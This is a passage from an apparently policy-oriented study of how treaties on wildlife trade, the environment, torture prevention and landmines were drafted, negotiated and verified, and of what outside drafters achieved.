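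Parties report to the secretariat on the permits they issue. A shipment should appear in the records of both the exporter and the importer, and a mismatch can be a sign of fraud or poor record-keeping. The method is cheap, and governments don't have to admit foreign inspectors, because each state's own officials do the checking at its own borders. This probably made the treaty easier to accept than one with visits by outsiders, such as the later agreements on prisons.

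The strongest penalty is a suspension of trade. If a party persistently fails to comply, the treaty's standing committee can recommend that the others stop trading with it in some or all listed species. *Enforcing CITES* (Sand 2013) ranks these sanctions among the treaty's most innovative and least known features. They work best against countries that earn money from legal wildlife exports, since a country with little legal trade has little to lose.

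These checks depend on national laws, which are often inadequate. *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (2025), a review by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, reports that 73 countries, or 40% of the parties, lacked in late 2023 the laws the treaty requires, though some had been parties for decades. Djibouti and Liberia still lacked them after other parties had suspended trade with them for that reason. Many authorities are also short of staff and money, and some may face corruption or political pressure.

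Even an honest permit office can record only the trade that passes through it. Andrew (1997), in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes forged permits, smuggling and the laundering of illegal specimens into legal trade. Because annual reports were late and patchy, the official trade figures were best read as minimums. Permits also don't cover anything that stays within a country, a limit they share with export controls on AI chips. Andrew cites an estimate that habitat loss or alteration threatens 68% of endangered mammal species, and finds that international trade is generally a smaller cause of extinction. IUCN had acknowledged in 1972 that its treaty could not deal with habitat destruction.

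It is hard to say how much the treaty has helped wildlife. Talbot thinks it has worked well for leopard skins and other goods that people buy to display, and less well for products they use in private, such as traditional remedies. The 2025 review found few clearly verifiable successes. It cites one study that found growing populations of listed vertebrates, but criticizes it for crediting the treaty alone with gains that other conservation work may have helped produce. The treaty has nearly universal membership and a working system of checks, but neither is good evidence that trade in most listed species is sustainable.

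### The Global Pact for the Environment

In 2017 a group of jurists drafted the Global Pact for the Environment, which would have gathered the general principles of environmental law into one binding treaty. President Emmanuel Macron of France took up the idea and held a summit on it in New York that September. French diplomats then negotiated a UN resolution in private, according to *Phase II*, a chapter on the campaign.

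On 10 May 2018, the General Assembly voted 143 in favour and 6 against, with 6 abstentions, according to the official record, *88th plenary meeting* (2018). The United States, Russia, Turkey, Syria, the Philippines and Iran voted against. Iran later told the UN that it had meant to abstain, which explains why press reports such as *UN takes step toward global environment pact opposed by US* (2018) counted 5 against and 7 abstaining.

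The resolution created a working group to look for gaps in environmental law and consider whether a new treaty was needed. It did not adopt the jurists' text or start treaty negotiations, but the objectors still thought it went too far. The American delegate complained that calling the resolution "Towards a Global Pact for the Environment" prejudged the discussion. He argued that many of the best environmental treaties were "narrowly tailored" to specific problems, and gave CITES as an example. Russia pointed out that more than 1,000 environmental instruments already existed and wanted states to implement those first. The Philippines feared that a general treaty would reopen principles that states had already agreed on, and objected to starting the process by a vote.

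Some of the support was conditional too. China voted in favour, but asked the working group to proceed by consensus and to respect national sovereignty over environmental resources. It also wanted the group to uphold the principle that rich and poor countries have different responsibilities.

The working group met three times in Nairobi in 2019. On 23 May, it agreed on recommendations that did not include a new treaty, as IISD's *Global Environment Pact Recommendations Forwarded to UNGA* (2019) reported. The Assembly endorsed the follow-up without a vote on 30 August, according to the UN's entry for the General Assembly's *Follow-up to the report of the Ad Hoc Open-ended Working Group* (2019). The only remaining plan was for a political declaration, which is not legally binding.

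States adopted the declaration in Nairobi in March 2022, at a meeting to mark the 50th anniversary of the UN Environment Programme. The pact's supporters had lobbied diplomats over the wording. They concluded in the Global Pact Coalition's *Special session of the UN Environment Assembly* (2022) that the declaration "falls far short of its ambitions". Governments never agreed to negotiate a pact, so they never reached the question of how to verify compliance with one.

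### Why one draft succeeded and the other failed

Both drafts had expert authors and a powerful sponsor, so neither factor explains the difference. But the sponsors had different interests. The United States had restricted its own imports before asking other countries to do the same, and each country that joined would make its law more effective. It was also a major buyer of wildlife, so its cooperation mattered to exporters. France had no comparable law that depended on other countries joining, and it could not offer them market access in return.

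The two texts also placed different demands on governments. CITES covered specific goods and left the choice of species to the parties, so a government could estimate its cost. It was much harder to predict what a binding set of general principles would require of a mine, a dam or a national budget. Events in Nairobi in 2022 support the American delegate's point about narrow treaties. In the same week that governments settled for the declaration, they agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2022), so they were still willing to consider new environmental treaties. But a narrow subject isn't enough by itself, as the American scientists who drafted a treaty on anti-satellite weapons had found.

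IUCN also spent almost ten years circulating and revising drafts, and by 1973 it had already heard objections from many governments. France, by contrast, went from Macron's summit to a vote in less than eight months, and both Russia and the Philippines complained about the process. More consultation might have won over the Philippines, but probably not the United States, which objected to the idea of a comprehensive treaty as well as to the timetable.

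The comparison is also complicated because the United States sponsored CITES but led the opposition to the failed pact. If it had backed the pact in 2018, the working group might have recommended negotiations despite the text's breadth. American support was important to CITES, but IUCN had made that support easier to give by writing a treaty that fitted a law Congress had already passed.

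## Prison inspections: a private draft against torture

By the mid-1970s international law already prohibited torture, but in peacetime no treaty gave outsiders a right to enter a police station and check. Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Geneva lawyer and former banker, proposed a treaty devoted almost entirely to inspections. An international committee could visit any place of detention in a member state without asking permission each time. His idea led to a European convention in 1987 and a UN protocol in 2002. Both kept the inspections, whereas the later bans on landmines and nuclear weapons have little routine inspection of their own.

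### Gautier's proposal

Gautier retired early and in 1974 began to study ways of stopping torture. *Torture* (MacDermot, Gautier and colleagues, 1980) recounts that he looked at letter-writing campaigns, public appeals and diplomatic pressure, and concluded that hardly anyone had tried international verification. His model was the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a right under the Geneva Conventions to visit prisoners of war. The Red Cross cannot punish a government, yet Gautier believed its visits had protected prisoners of war even under the Nazis. The Red Cross also visited political prisoners in some countries, but only with permission, and governments usually kept it out of their interrogation centres. Gautier wanted inspectors to have a legal right to enter interrogation centres too.

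He thought visits would work better than complaints. A government accused in a complaint defends itself and calls on its allies, and the case can take years, but the danger of torture is greatest in the hours, days and weeks after an arrest. Routine visits would involve no accusation, and a confidential report would let a government correct abuses without public humiliation.

Gautier did not expect most governments to agree. He estimated, without giving a source, that 40% of states were free of torture, 40% had it sporadically and 20% used it systematically. States in the first group would join first and test the system, and their membership would protect their citizens if a repressive government later took power. He believed that the more effective a treaty was, the fewer states would ratify it, and he preferred to begin with a few.

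The Swiss government had commissioned a study on protecting political prisoners, and an official invited Gautier to take part. He drafted the study's conclusions, so his proposal reached ministers in March 1976. The following January, he and his supporters founded the Swiss Committee against Torture, and in May a group of experts turned the proposal into a draft convention. The government rejected the proposal in June 1977 as idealistic and a possible threat to the Red Cross's work, although the Red Cross had already promised its support. The Swiss parliament told the government to keep pursuing the proposal.

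In February 1978 the UN Commission on Human Rights received two rival drafts of a general convention against torture, one from Sweden and the other from an association of criminal lawyers. The Swedish draft allowed an inquiry into systematic torture, but inspectors could visit the country only if its government agreed. The lawyers' draft did not provide for inquiries. Niall MacDermot, who led the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group based in Geneva, suggested turning Gautier's text into an optional protocol, a separate treaty that parties to the main convention can choose to join. Governments could then accept the general convention without accepting inspections, and Gautier's supporters no longer had to compete with Sweden.

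Costa Rica submitted the protocol to the UN on 6 March 1980, with support from Barbados, Nicaragua and Panama. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Draft Optional Protocol to the Draft International Convention against Torture* (1980) credits the text to the International Commission of Jurists. Costa Rica asked the UN to delay discussing it until the main convention was finished, which happened in December 1984.

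### A trial in Europe

Meanwhile the drafters had found another forum in the Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights and has a Parliamentary Assembly of national legislators. After two members proposed resolutions on torture in 1981, the legislator preparing the assembly's report asked the International Commission of Jurists and the Swiss Committee to write a European version of the draft. On 28 September 1983 the assembly recommended that governments adopt it. The assembly's *Protection of detainees from torture and from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment* (1983) explained that nobody could expect such a system to start working "rapidly and faultlessly throughout the world".

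Europe was a favourable place to start because it had far fewer governments to persuade, and they had already accepted a court that heard human rights complaints. Government experts revised the text at seven meetings between May 1984 and June 1986, consulting its drafters and the Red Cross. Ministers adopted the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture on 26 June 1987. It came into force in 1989, and 19 states had ratified it by January 1991. Every member of the Council of Europe has since joined.

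The convention set up a committee with one independent member for each party. Under the treaty, reproduced with an official commentary in the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002), the committee periodically visits every party and makes extra visits when it thinks they are necessary. It must notify the government first, but it can then enter any place of detention at any time. The treaty sets no minimum notice, though under the commentary the committee is expected to give reasonable notice in most cases. Inspectors can move freely inside, interview prisoners in private and talk to their families, lawyers and doctors.

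The committee then sends the government a confidential report with recommendations, which it publishes if the government asks. It is not a court and cannot order compensation. Its only sanction is a public statement, which it can make by a two-thirds vote if a government fails to cooperate or refuses to improve conditions. It has rarely done this. The first statement, in 1992, was about Turkey, and later ones were about Russia, Greece, Belgium, Bulgaria and Azerbaijan.

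Governments had weakened the outside draft in several places. The 1983 text gave them no right to postpone a visit. Under the final treaty they can object in exceptional circumstances, on grounds of national defence, public safety, serious disorder, a prisoner's health or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. The exception for interrogations is the most troubling, because Gautier had designed the system to protect people during interrogation. But an objection does not cancel a visit. The government must immediately discuss other arrangements with the committee, such as moving the prisoner somewhere the committee can go, and must give it information about the prisoner until the visit takes place.

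Governments also raised the majority needed for a public statement from half to two-thirds, and the number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect from five to seven. In *Draft European convention for the prevention of torture* (1987), the Parliamentary Assembly asked them to restore the threshold of five ratifications and to lengthen committee members' terms from four years to six, but the final treaty did neither. The assembly approved the rest of the text as a balance between an ideal system and one that many states would join.

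### Deadlock and compromise at the UN

Costa Rica came back to the UN with a new draft in 1991. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Letter dated 15 January 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (1991), experts from 21 countries had written it in Geneva at the invitation of non-governmental groups, including the two behind the original. The letter cited the European convention as proof that governments would accept such a system. The new draft copied the European rule on notice but allowed a visit to be postponed only because of serious disorder in the place to be visited.

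The European trial did not persuade everyone else. A UN working group spent ten years on the protocol, and by 2001 its members still disagreed about when inspectors could visit, what access they would have, what should follow a visit and whether states could make reservations. Mexico then proposed that national bodies should do much of the inspecting, while the European Union wanted to keep a strong international committee. In January 2002 the chair, Elizabeth Odio Benito of Costa Rica, offered a compromise in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Draft Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002), which included both national bodies and an international committee.

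Under the compromise, each party must have at least one independent national body that regularly visits places of detention. A UN subcommittee makes its own visits and advises the national bodies. Local inspectors can return to a prison far more often than a small international committee, and they know the language and the law. However, their budget and often their appointments depend on the government whose prisons they inspect.

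Supporters decided not to wait for consensus. The UN Commission on Human Rights adopted the text on 22 April 2002, and it went to the UN's Economic and Social Council in July. The council rejected a United States proposal to reopen the negotiations by 29 votes to 15, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Following Vote, Economic and Social Council Recommends General Assembly Adoption* (2002). It then approved the protocol by 35 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. In *ICJ welcomes UN-ECOSOC adoption of treaty to prevent torture* (2002), the International Commission of Jurists said the American proposal would probably have ended the treaty's chances for the foreseeable future.

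In July the United States called some provisions intrusive (RFE/RL 2002), but by November it was arguing that the inspections were too weak. In *U.S. Opposes Additional U.N. Torture Oversight Group* (2002), the State Department complained that the subcommittee would schedule its visits in advance and that many of the worst offenders would stay outside the treaty. It also objected to paying 22% of the cost through the UN budget. The criticism of scheduled visits was fair, since the drafts of 1980 and 1991 had both allowed extra visits whenever the inspectors thought them necessary. But reopening the text could easily have produced something weaker, because other opponents wanted less inspection. Libya, for example, said the protocol violated national sovereignty, and Japan had concerns about the domestic inspections, according to the United Nations' *Social Committee Text Provides for 'Regular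 Visits'*.

The General Assembly adopted the protocol on 18 December 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) records that the United States, Nigeria, Palau and the Marshall Islands voted against it, although the Marshall Islands had co-sponsored the resolution. Those abstaining included China, Russia, India, Japan, Australia, Cuba, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Amnesty International's *UN Adopts Protocol to Prevent Torture* (2002) credited Costa Rica as the main proponent and Switzerland as the lead supporter. The Swiss government had rejected Gautier's plan 25 years earlier.

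The protocol came into force in June 2006, after 20 ratifications. Switzerland had signed in 2004 but was not yet a party, as Beaumont reported for the news service Swissinfo. It ratified in 2009. The protocol now has more than 90 parties. They include Nigeria, which had voted against it, and Australia, which had abstained, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Japan.

### What survived from the draft

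The table compares the text that Costa Rica submitted in 1980 with the two treaties.

| Provision | Draft of 1980 | European convention, 1987 | UN protocol, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places open to inspectors | Any place where people are held for any reason | Any place where a public authority holds people | Any place where people are or may be held by a public authority or with its consent |
| Notice | Government learns of the mission, but not which places | Government learns of the mission; inspectors can add places at any time | Government learns of the visiting programme; inspectors choose the places |
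| Extra visits | Whenever they appear necessary | Whenever they appear necessary | Only a short follow-up to a regular visit |
| Private interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounds for objecting to a visit | None, though a state can reject a particular inspector | Defence, public safety, disorder, health, urgent interrogation | Defence, public safety, natural disaster, serious disorder |
| Publicity without the state's consent | Inspecting committee decides by simple majority | Inspecting committee decides by two-thirds majority | The separate UN Committee against Torture decides by simple majority, at the inspectors' request |
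| National inspection bodies | None | None | Compulsory |
| Reservations | Not mentioned | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Ratifications needed to start | 5 | 7 | 20 |

Both treaties kept Gautier's central rule that a government consents once, when it ratifies, and not again before each visit. They kept private interviews and access to police stations as well as prisons. In return, governments gained some power to delay inspectors and made it harder to criticise them in public. The UN inspectors, unlike the European committee, also lost the power to respond quickly to reports of torture. The UN General Assembly's text also lets a state postpone either the international or the national inspections for three years after it ratifies, with a possible two-year extension.

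This is strong evidence of influence. Costa Rica formally proposed the outsiders' text, its main obligation became law twice, and the rival drafts of 1978 contained nothing like it. Gautier's supporters could point to a working precedent, since about 80 countries had voluntarily let the Red Cross into their prisons. They also asked little of governments that did not torture, which would give up some privacy but no weapons or trade, and could join without worrying whether their rivals would.

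Starting in Europe helped too, though less than supporters of that approach had hoped. It produced a working committee 17 years before the UN protocol took effect, and Costa Rica could cite that committee as an example. But no other region copied it, and the UN negotiations still took ten years. The European start also meant that many early members of the UN system were already subject to inspection. According to the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, 14 European states belonged to both treaties when the UN subcommittee was about to start work.

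### Whether visits reduce ill-treatment

The evidence that persuaded people in 1980 was thin. MacDermot wrote that torture had fallen markedly in Greece in 1971 and in Iran in 1977 and 1978, when the Red Cross could visit every place of detention, including interrogation centres. He gave no figures, and he was campaigning for the protocol. Both governments were also under foreign pressure over their human rights records, so they may have been reducing torture for reasons other than the visits.

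In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), the best-known later study, Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over 30 years. They found that independent monitoring was associated with less torture, but that safeguards during detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor, had a stronger effect. Visits did not rank first, which is notable because the Association for the Prevention of Torture, as the Swiss Committee is now called, commissioned the study. The effects of visits and safeguards are hard to separate, however, because inspectors often recommend these safeguards and check whether the police apply them.

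Visits also depend on cooperation. MacDermot admitted that no system could defeat a government determined to cheat, for instance by moving victims before inspectors arrived, but he thought the obstruction would be revealing. The UN subcommittee met obstruction in Australia, where it suspended a visit in October 2022 after two states, New South Wales and Queensland, denied it access to some facilities. It ended the visit the following February without having gained access to those facilities. The refusal was public and embarrassing, but the inspectors had no way to overcome it.

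Gautier and MacDermot also expected the treaty to restrain later, more repressive governments, because withdrawing would look like admitting they intended to torture. In September 2025, Russia passed a law to withdraw from the European convention, which it had ratified in 1998.

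## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans made without the major military powers

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, often called the Ottawa treaty, bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these mines. Campaign groups created the demand for a ban and improved the text, but a government official wrote the first draft. The treaty's supporters chose to go ahead without the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined since.

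### From Geneva to Ottawa

In 1994, all states still regarded landmines as legal weapons, according to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). The campaign against them had begun in October 1991, when the heads of an American veterans' foundation and a German medical charity decided to build a worldwide movement, which became the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It grew from at most 70 organisations at its first conference in 1993 to more than 1,300 by 1999 (Brem and Rutherford, *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?*, 2001). Its members included surgeons, mine-clearance teams and human rights lawyers, who told governments and reporters about civilians maimed long after wars had ended.

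Rutherford argues that these groups put landmines on the international agenda and persuaded governments to treat them as a humanitarian problem instead of a military one. He lost both legs to a mine and campaigned for the ban, so he is not neutral, but the timing supports his argument. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, after more than three years of campaigning.

The obvious place to seek an international ban was the CCW, a forum on conventional weapons that decides by consensus and already had a protocol on landmines. Its members reviewed the protocol in Vienna and Geneva between September 1995 and May 1996. They banned anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find, and required mines outside marked areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments could delay complying with the ban on undetectable mines for nine years.

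*An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history by two members of the Red Cross delegation (Maslen and Herby, 1998), reports that more than 40 states supported a total ban by the end of the review. But only four backed language calling for one at the conference, according to Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Many governments evidently favored a ban but would not press for it in a forum that required consensus.

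As the review closed, Canada announced a meeting of states that favoured a ban, and fifty took part in Ottawa in October 1996. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not told the delegates of this plan in advance. The campaign, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General endorsed the deadline at once.

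The organisers then kept opponents from controlling the talks. Brem and Rutherford quote an adviser to Axworthy who called the method "self-selection". The organisers circulated a declaration before each main conference. States that would sign it could take part in full, while the others could only observe.

Austria hosted a meeting on the text in Vienna in February 1997, which 111 states attended, and Germany held one on verification in Bonn in April. In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration that sent the latest Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo. The conference opened on 1 September and received far more press attention because Diana, Princess of Wales, who had championed the ban, had died the day before. Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September. In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed it, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The campaign and its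 coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

### Who wrote the text

Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat, wrote the first draft of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Austria sent it out through its embassies in November 1996, according to the convention's official history, *Adoption of the Convention*. Maslen and Herby say the draft drew on the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. It already contained a complete ban, deadlines for destroying mines and a duty to report.

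The campaign's draft treaty is dated January 1997, about two months later. It went to governments as a separate document, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998). Wurst reported that the Austrian text incorporated a number of elements from the campaign's draft, but did not say which. The campaign's main demands in Vienna were a ban without exceptions, the destruction of existing mines and detailed reporting. Ehrlich's draft had included all three before the campaign's text appeared, so similarities between the two documents are weak evidence that the campaign's draft influenced his.

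Particular amendments are better evidence. The 1996 protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person was present, near or touching it. A government could therefore keep a mine by claiming the mine had another primary purpose. Ehrlich's first draft kept the word "primarily". The Red Cross and the campaign called for its removal in Vienna, where governments were about evenly divided. Austria's second draft, dated 14 March, left it out.

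As a concession, the new definition exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The exemption followed an earlier statement by Germany and more than 20 other states. Campaigners objected that some of these mines would injure a passer-by just as an anti-personnel mine would.

The Red Cross also broke a deadlock over clearance. Ehrlich had allowed five years to remove mines already in the ground, with a possible two more, and heavily mined countries said they could not meet that deadline. Some states wanted no deadline. Britain sought an exception for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind. The Red Cross proposed a ten-year limit with extensions for countries that needed them, and the conference adopted it.

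None of the three Austrian drafts provided for people injured by mines. The Red Cross asked for an article on their care and rehabilitation, and the campaign asked that it also cover their return to social and economic life. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included someone from a non-governmental group in their Oslo delegations. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that some of these people negotiated the article on assistance for their governments. The campaign itself attended as an observer, without a vote.

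The table shows what became of the main outside demands.

| Demand | Who made it | First Austrian draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "primarily" from the definition | Red Cross and campaign | Word included | Word removed |
| Ten years for clearance, with extensions | Red Cross | Five years, plus two | Ten years, with renewable extensions |
| Help for victims | Red Cross and campaign | None | States able to help must do so |
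| Explicit duties for rebel groups | Campaign, with Colombia | None | None, but governments must suppress violations on their territory |
| Tight limit on mines kept for training | Campaign | "Small amounts" | "Minimum number absolutely necessary" |
| Detailed rules on national enforcement | Red Cross | Universal jurisdiction over deadly use in war | General duty to pass laws and penalties |
| Independent investigation of reported use | Red Cross | Inspections ordered by a board of experts | Missions authorised by a majority of parties |

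The failure of the demand on training mines showed in the numbers that states planned to keep. Several delegations said in Oslo that one or two thousand mines would be enough for training. Austria later announced that it would keep 58 and Norway 50, while Italy and Spain each planned to keep 10,000.

The campaign influenced the treaty mostly by creating the demand that Austria and Canada met. It did not supply the base text, and a state had proposed a complete ban before the campaign's draft existed. Amendments from outside government also mattered, because a treaty with the old definition would have been much easier to evade.

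### The American demands at Oslo

The United States had only observed the earlier meetings. It preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where it hoped to negotiate with Russia and China and obtain an exception for Korea. On 18 August 1997, it announced that it would participate fully in the Oslo conference, which began two weeks later.

American negotiators wanted to keep using mines in Korea. They also wanted to keep an air-dropped weapon that scattered both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, because the anti-personnel mines stopped enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. Their other requests included a long transition period and a right to withdraw if attacked.

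President Clinton defended the first two demands in a statement on 17 September. He said 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers, and that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements came. The mines lay in a border zone without villages, so they were not causing the civilian injuries that had prompted the treaty. He also complained that the text would ban American anti-tank systems while allowing those of other countries.

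The complaint about anti-tank systems had some merit, since the exemption for anti-handling devices suited several European armies. But the American solution would have opened a large gap in the treaty by treating any anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine as an anti-handling device. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The proposal also did not define "near".

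Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands. Most other delegations refused, especially those from heavily mined countries. About a third of the full participants were African states, enough to deny any concession a two-thirds majority if they voted together. Other governments also wanted exceptions, so one for Korea would have been hard to confine to Korea. Venezuela, for example, sought a right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened.

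Delegates also doubted that concessions to the United States would win more signatures. Velin reports a common view that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the near future, however far the conference weakened the text for the United States. Some thought the United States was not ready to sign either. After a late call between Clinton and the Canadian prime minister, negotiators considered a deal in which the United States would drop all its demands except a long transition period. The campaign and the governments that wanted the strictest ban denounced it. The Americans withdrew when they saw they would lose a vote.

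Delegates in Oslo proposed at least 57 amendments but never held a vote. The two-thirds rule still shaped the outcome, because it let the South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, follow the majority's view without waiting for every objector to agree. Under the consensus rule, the United States could have insisted on its exceptions or blocked the treaty.

Clinton promised to develop alternatives to anti-personnel mines, and in May 1998 his government said it aimed to sign the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006, but the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas also stayed out. Britain, France and most other NATO members signed. A few reluctant states joined later, including Turkey in 2003 and Finland in 2012.

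Russia's ambassador to the UN, Sergey Lavrov, warned in 1996 that a treaty without the full participation of the major producers "would be senseless". Wurst answered that France and China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after more than 20 years outside it. The largest military powers have now stayed outside the landmine treaty for longer than that.

### The dispute over inspections

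Ehrlich's first draft had strong verification provisions. Any party could request an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. A board of experts would reject frivolous requests and, if the evidence was sufficient, order the inspection within 24 hours (Walkling, 1997, *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*).

The verification system was the most unpopular part of the draft in Vienna. Some delegates feared intrusion by foreign inspectors, and others thought nobody could enforce the system. Walkling reported that no delegate supported any verification regime. Maslen and Herby remember a more divided meeting, in which some governments wanted checks as thorough as those in earlier disarmament treaties.

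Germany led the governments that wanted more than self-reporting. It circulated an options paper and held the Bonn meeting to discuss it. Australia also wanted a treaty closer to traditional arms control, and Uruguay warned that a text without effective checks would only express good intentions. Mexico led the opposition, arguing that verification was impractical and did not belong in humanitarian law. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland said in Brussels that detailed checks were unnecessary and might discourage states from joining. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, preferred cooperation to trying to catch violators, because mined countries in Central America were eager to comply in return for help.

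The Red Cross wanted as much verification as possible, including independent investigation of credible reports of use. But it also urged states not to let the issue hold up the ban. It argued that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons, even though those bans had no verification provisions.

The practical argument for lighter checks was partly that anti-personnel mines can be made without a large factory and are easy to hide or smuggle. One Western negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred illegal mines would matter less than a secret nuclear test, since the humanitarian crisis came from widespread use. Widespread use is also hard to hide for long because people get hurt. This reasoning works for landmines, but a small violation of some other treaties could be far more dangerous.

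After Bonn, the draft no longer contained the words "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection". The final treaty relies first on reports. Within 180 days of becoming bound, a party must tell the UN Secretary-General the number and types of mines it has stockpiled, where its mined areas are, and how far it has got in destroying the mines. It must update the report every year by 30 April.

If one party doubts another's compliance, the treaty sets out these steps:

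1. It sends a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer is missing or unsatisfactory, it can take the matter to the next annual meeting or propose a special one. A special meeting needs the support of at least a third of the parties within 14 days, and must open within a further 14.
3. The meeting can authorise a fact-finding mission by a majority of those present and voting.
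4. The mission arrives after at least 72 hours' notice. It can stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site, and the government must give it access to relevant places under its control.
5. After reading the mission's report, the parties can ask the government to correct the problem by a certain date.

If the accused government uses all the time allowed, about two months can pass before a mission arrives. Ehrlich's experts would have ordered an inspection in a day. A majority of the parties must also vote to send the mission to a fellow member, which is politically harder than leaving the decision to technical experts. But once they approve it, the government cannot lawfully refuse, so the system is stronger than voluntary inspection.

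### Landmine Monitor

The campaign set up a monitoring project, Landmine Monitor, in 1998. Its researchers compare governments' reports with field research, press coverage and hospital or police records. They publish the results each year, including accusations that governments are reluctant to make against each other. Maslen and Herby had expected such a citizens' project to complement the treaty's procedures.

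The annual reports cover countries outside the treaty as well as its parties, and they name parties that miss their deadlines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) listed Greece and Ukraine as still holding mines they should have destroyed. Such reporting puts pressure on governments at little cost to the parties and requires no majority vote.

Landmine Monitor has filled much of the gap in information, but its researchers, unlike inspectors with a legal right of access, have no right to enter a military base. They also work for an organisation that campaigns for the treaty. In disputed areas, they may be unable to establish who laid a mine. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow party to the treaty, of laying new mines along their border, one of several allegations reported by Common Dreams. The Monitor's 2026 edition found evidence of new use there but could not confirm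 who was responsible.

### Use, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor. This figure comes largely from governments' own reports, but many states had no other treaty obligation to destroy their stocks.

Clearance has gone more slowly. Landmine Monitor counted 31 parties that had finished by late 2025 (Landmine Monitor, 2025). The United Nations reported that Oman was the first to finish since 2020. At least 65 states and other areas still have confirmed or suspected contamination, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by MAG, a mine-clearance charity that helped found the campaign.

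Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that 84% were civilians. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for half the total, with 1,891 and 1,602 casualties.

That pattern is consistent with the treaty restraining its members, but it is weak evidence, because countries at peace find it easier to give up mines and would have fewer casualties anyway. The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines alone show the same trend, tripling between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025).

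Recent casualty figures are hard to compare with those from the 1990s. Rutherford cited an estimate that landmines killed more than 24,000 people a year, while Landmine Monitor counts only the deaths and injuries it can document. Some of the apparent fall may therefore come from better counting. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says new use, production and acquisition contributed to the latest rise.

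The treaty's effect on governments outside it is mixed. Some limited their mine exports, but the main examples came before the treaty was signed in 1997. Congress stopped American exports in 1992, and Russia suspended exports of certain types in 1994. The early campaign may have encouraged these steps, but the treaty cannot have caused them. The American policy lasted until 2024, when the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, as Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* recounts. Ukraine was a party to the treaty and had promised not to acquire any.

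The governments of Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, all outside the Mine Ban Treaty, have used mines in recent years, as have armed groups in at least a dozen countries. In 2023, Russia became the first state to vote against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024). Until then, even governments that refused to join had abstained.

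### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later, much as mines do. When CCW members could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to negotiate one elsewhere. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008 and began signing it in Oslo that December. MAG says the mine treaty inspired the convention.

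The campaign against cluster munitions closely copied the landmine campaign, with a small group of committed governments, a coalition of private groups and a short deadline. The result was also similar, with more than 100 states joining and the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel staying out. Verification is lighter than under the landmine treaty. Parties report on their stocks and can ask each other for explanations, but the treaty itself sets out no procedure for compulsory fact-finding missions. It also lets parties take part in military operations with states that use cluster munitions, which made it easier for American allies to join. Lithuania became the first party to leave, in March 2025.

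### Withdrawals on Russia's border

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. No state had left it before. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at about the same time, which left the treaty with 162 parties. Finland has since announced a plan to acquire a million landmines.

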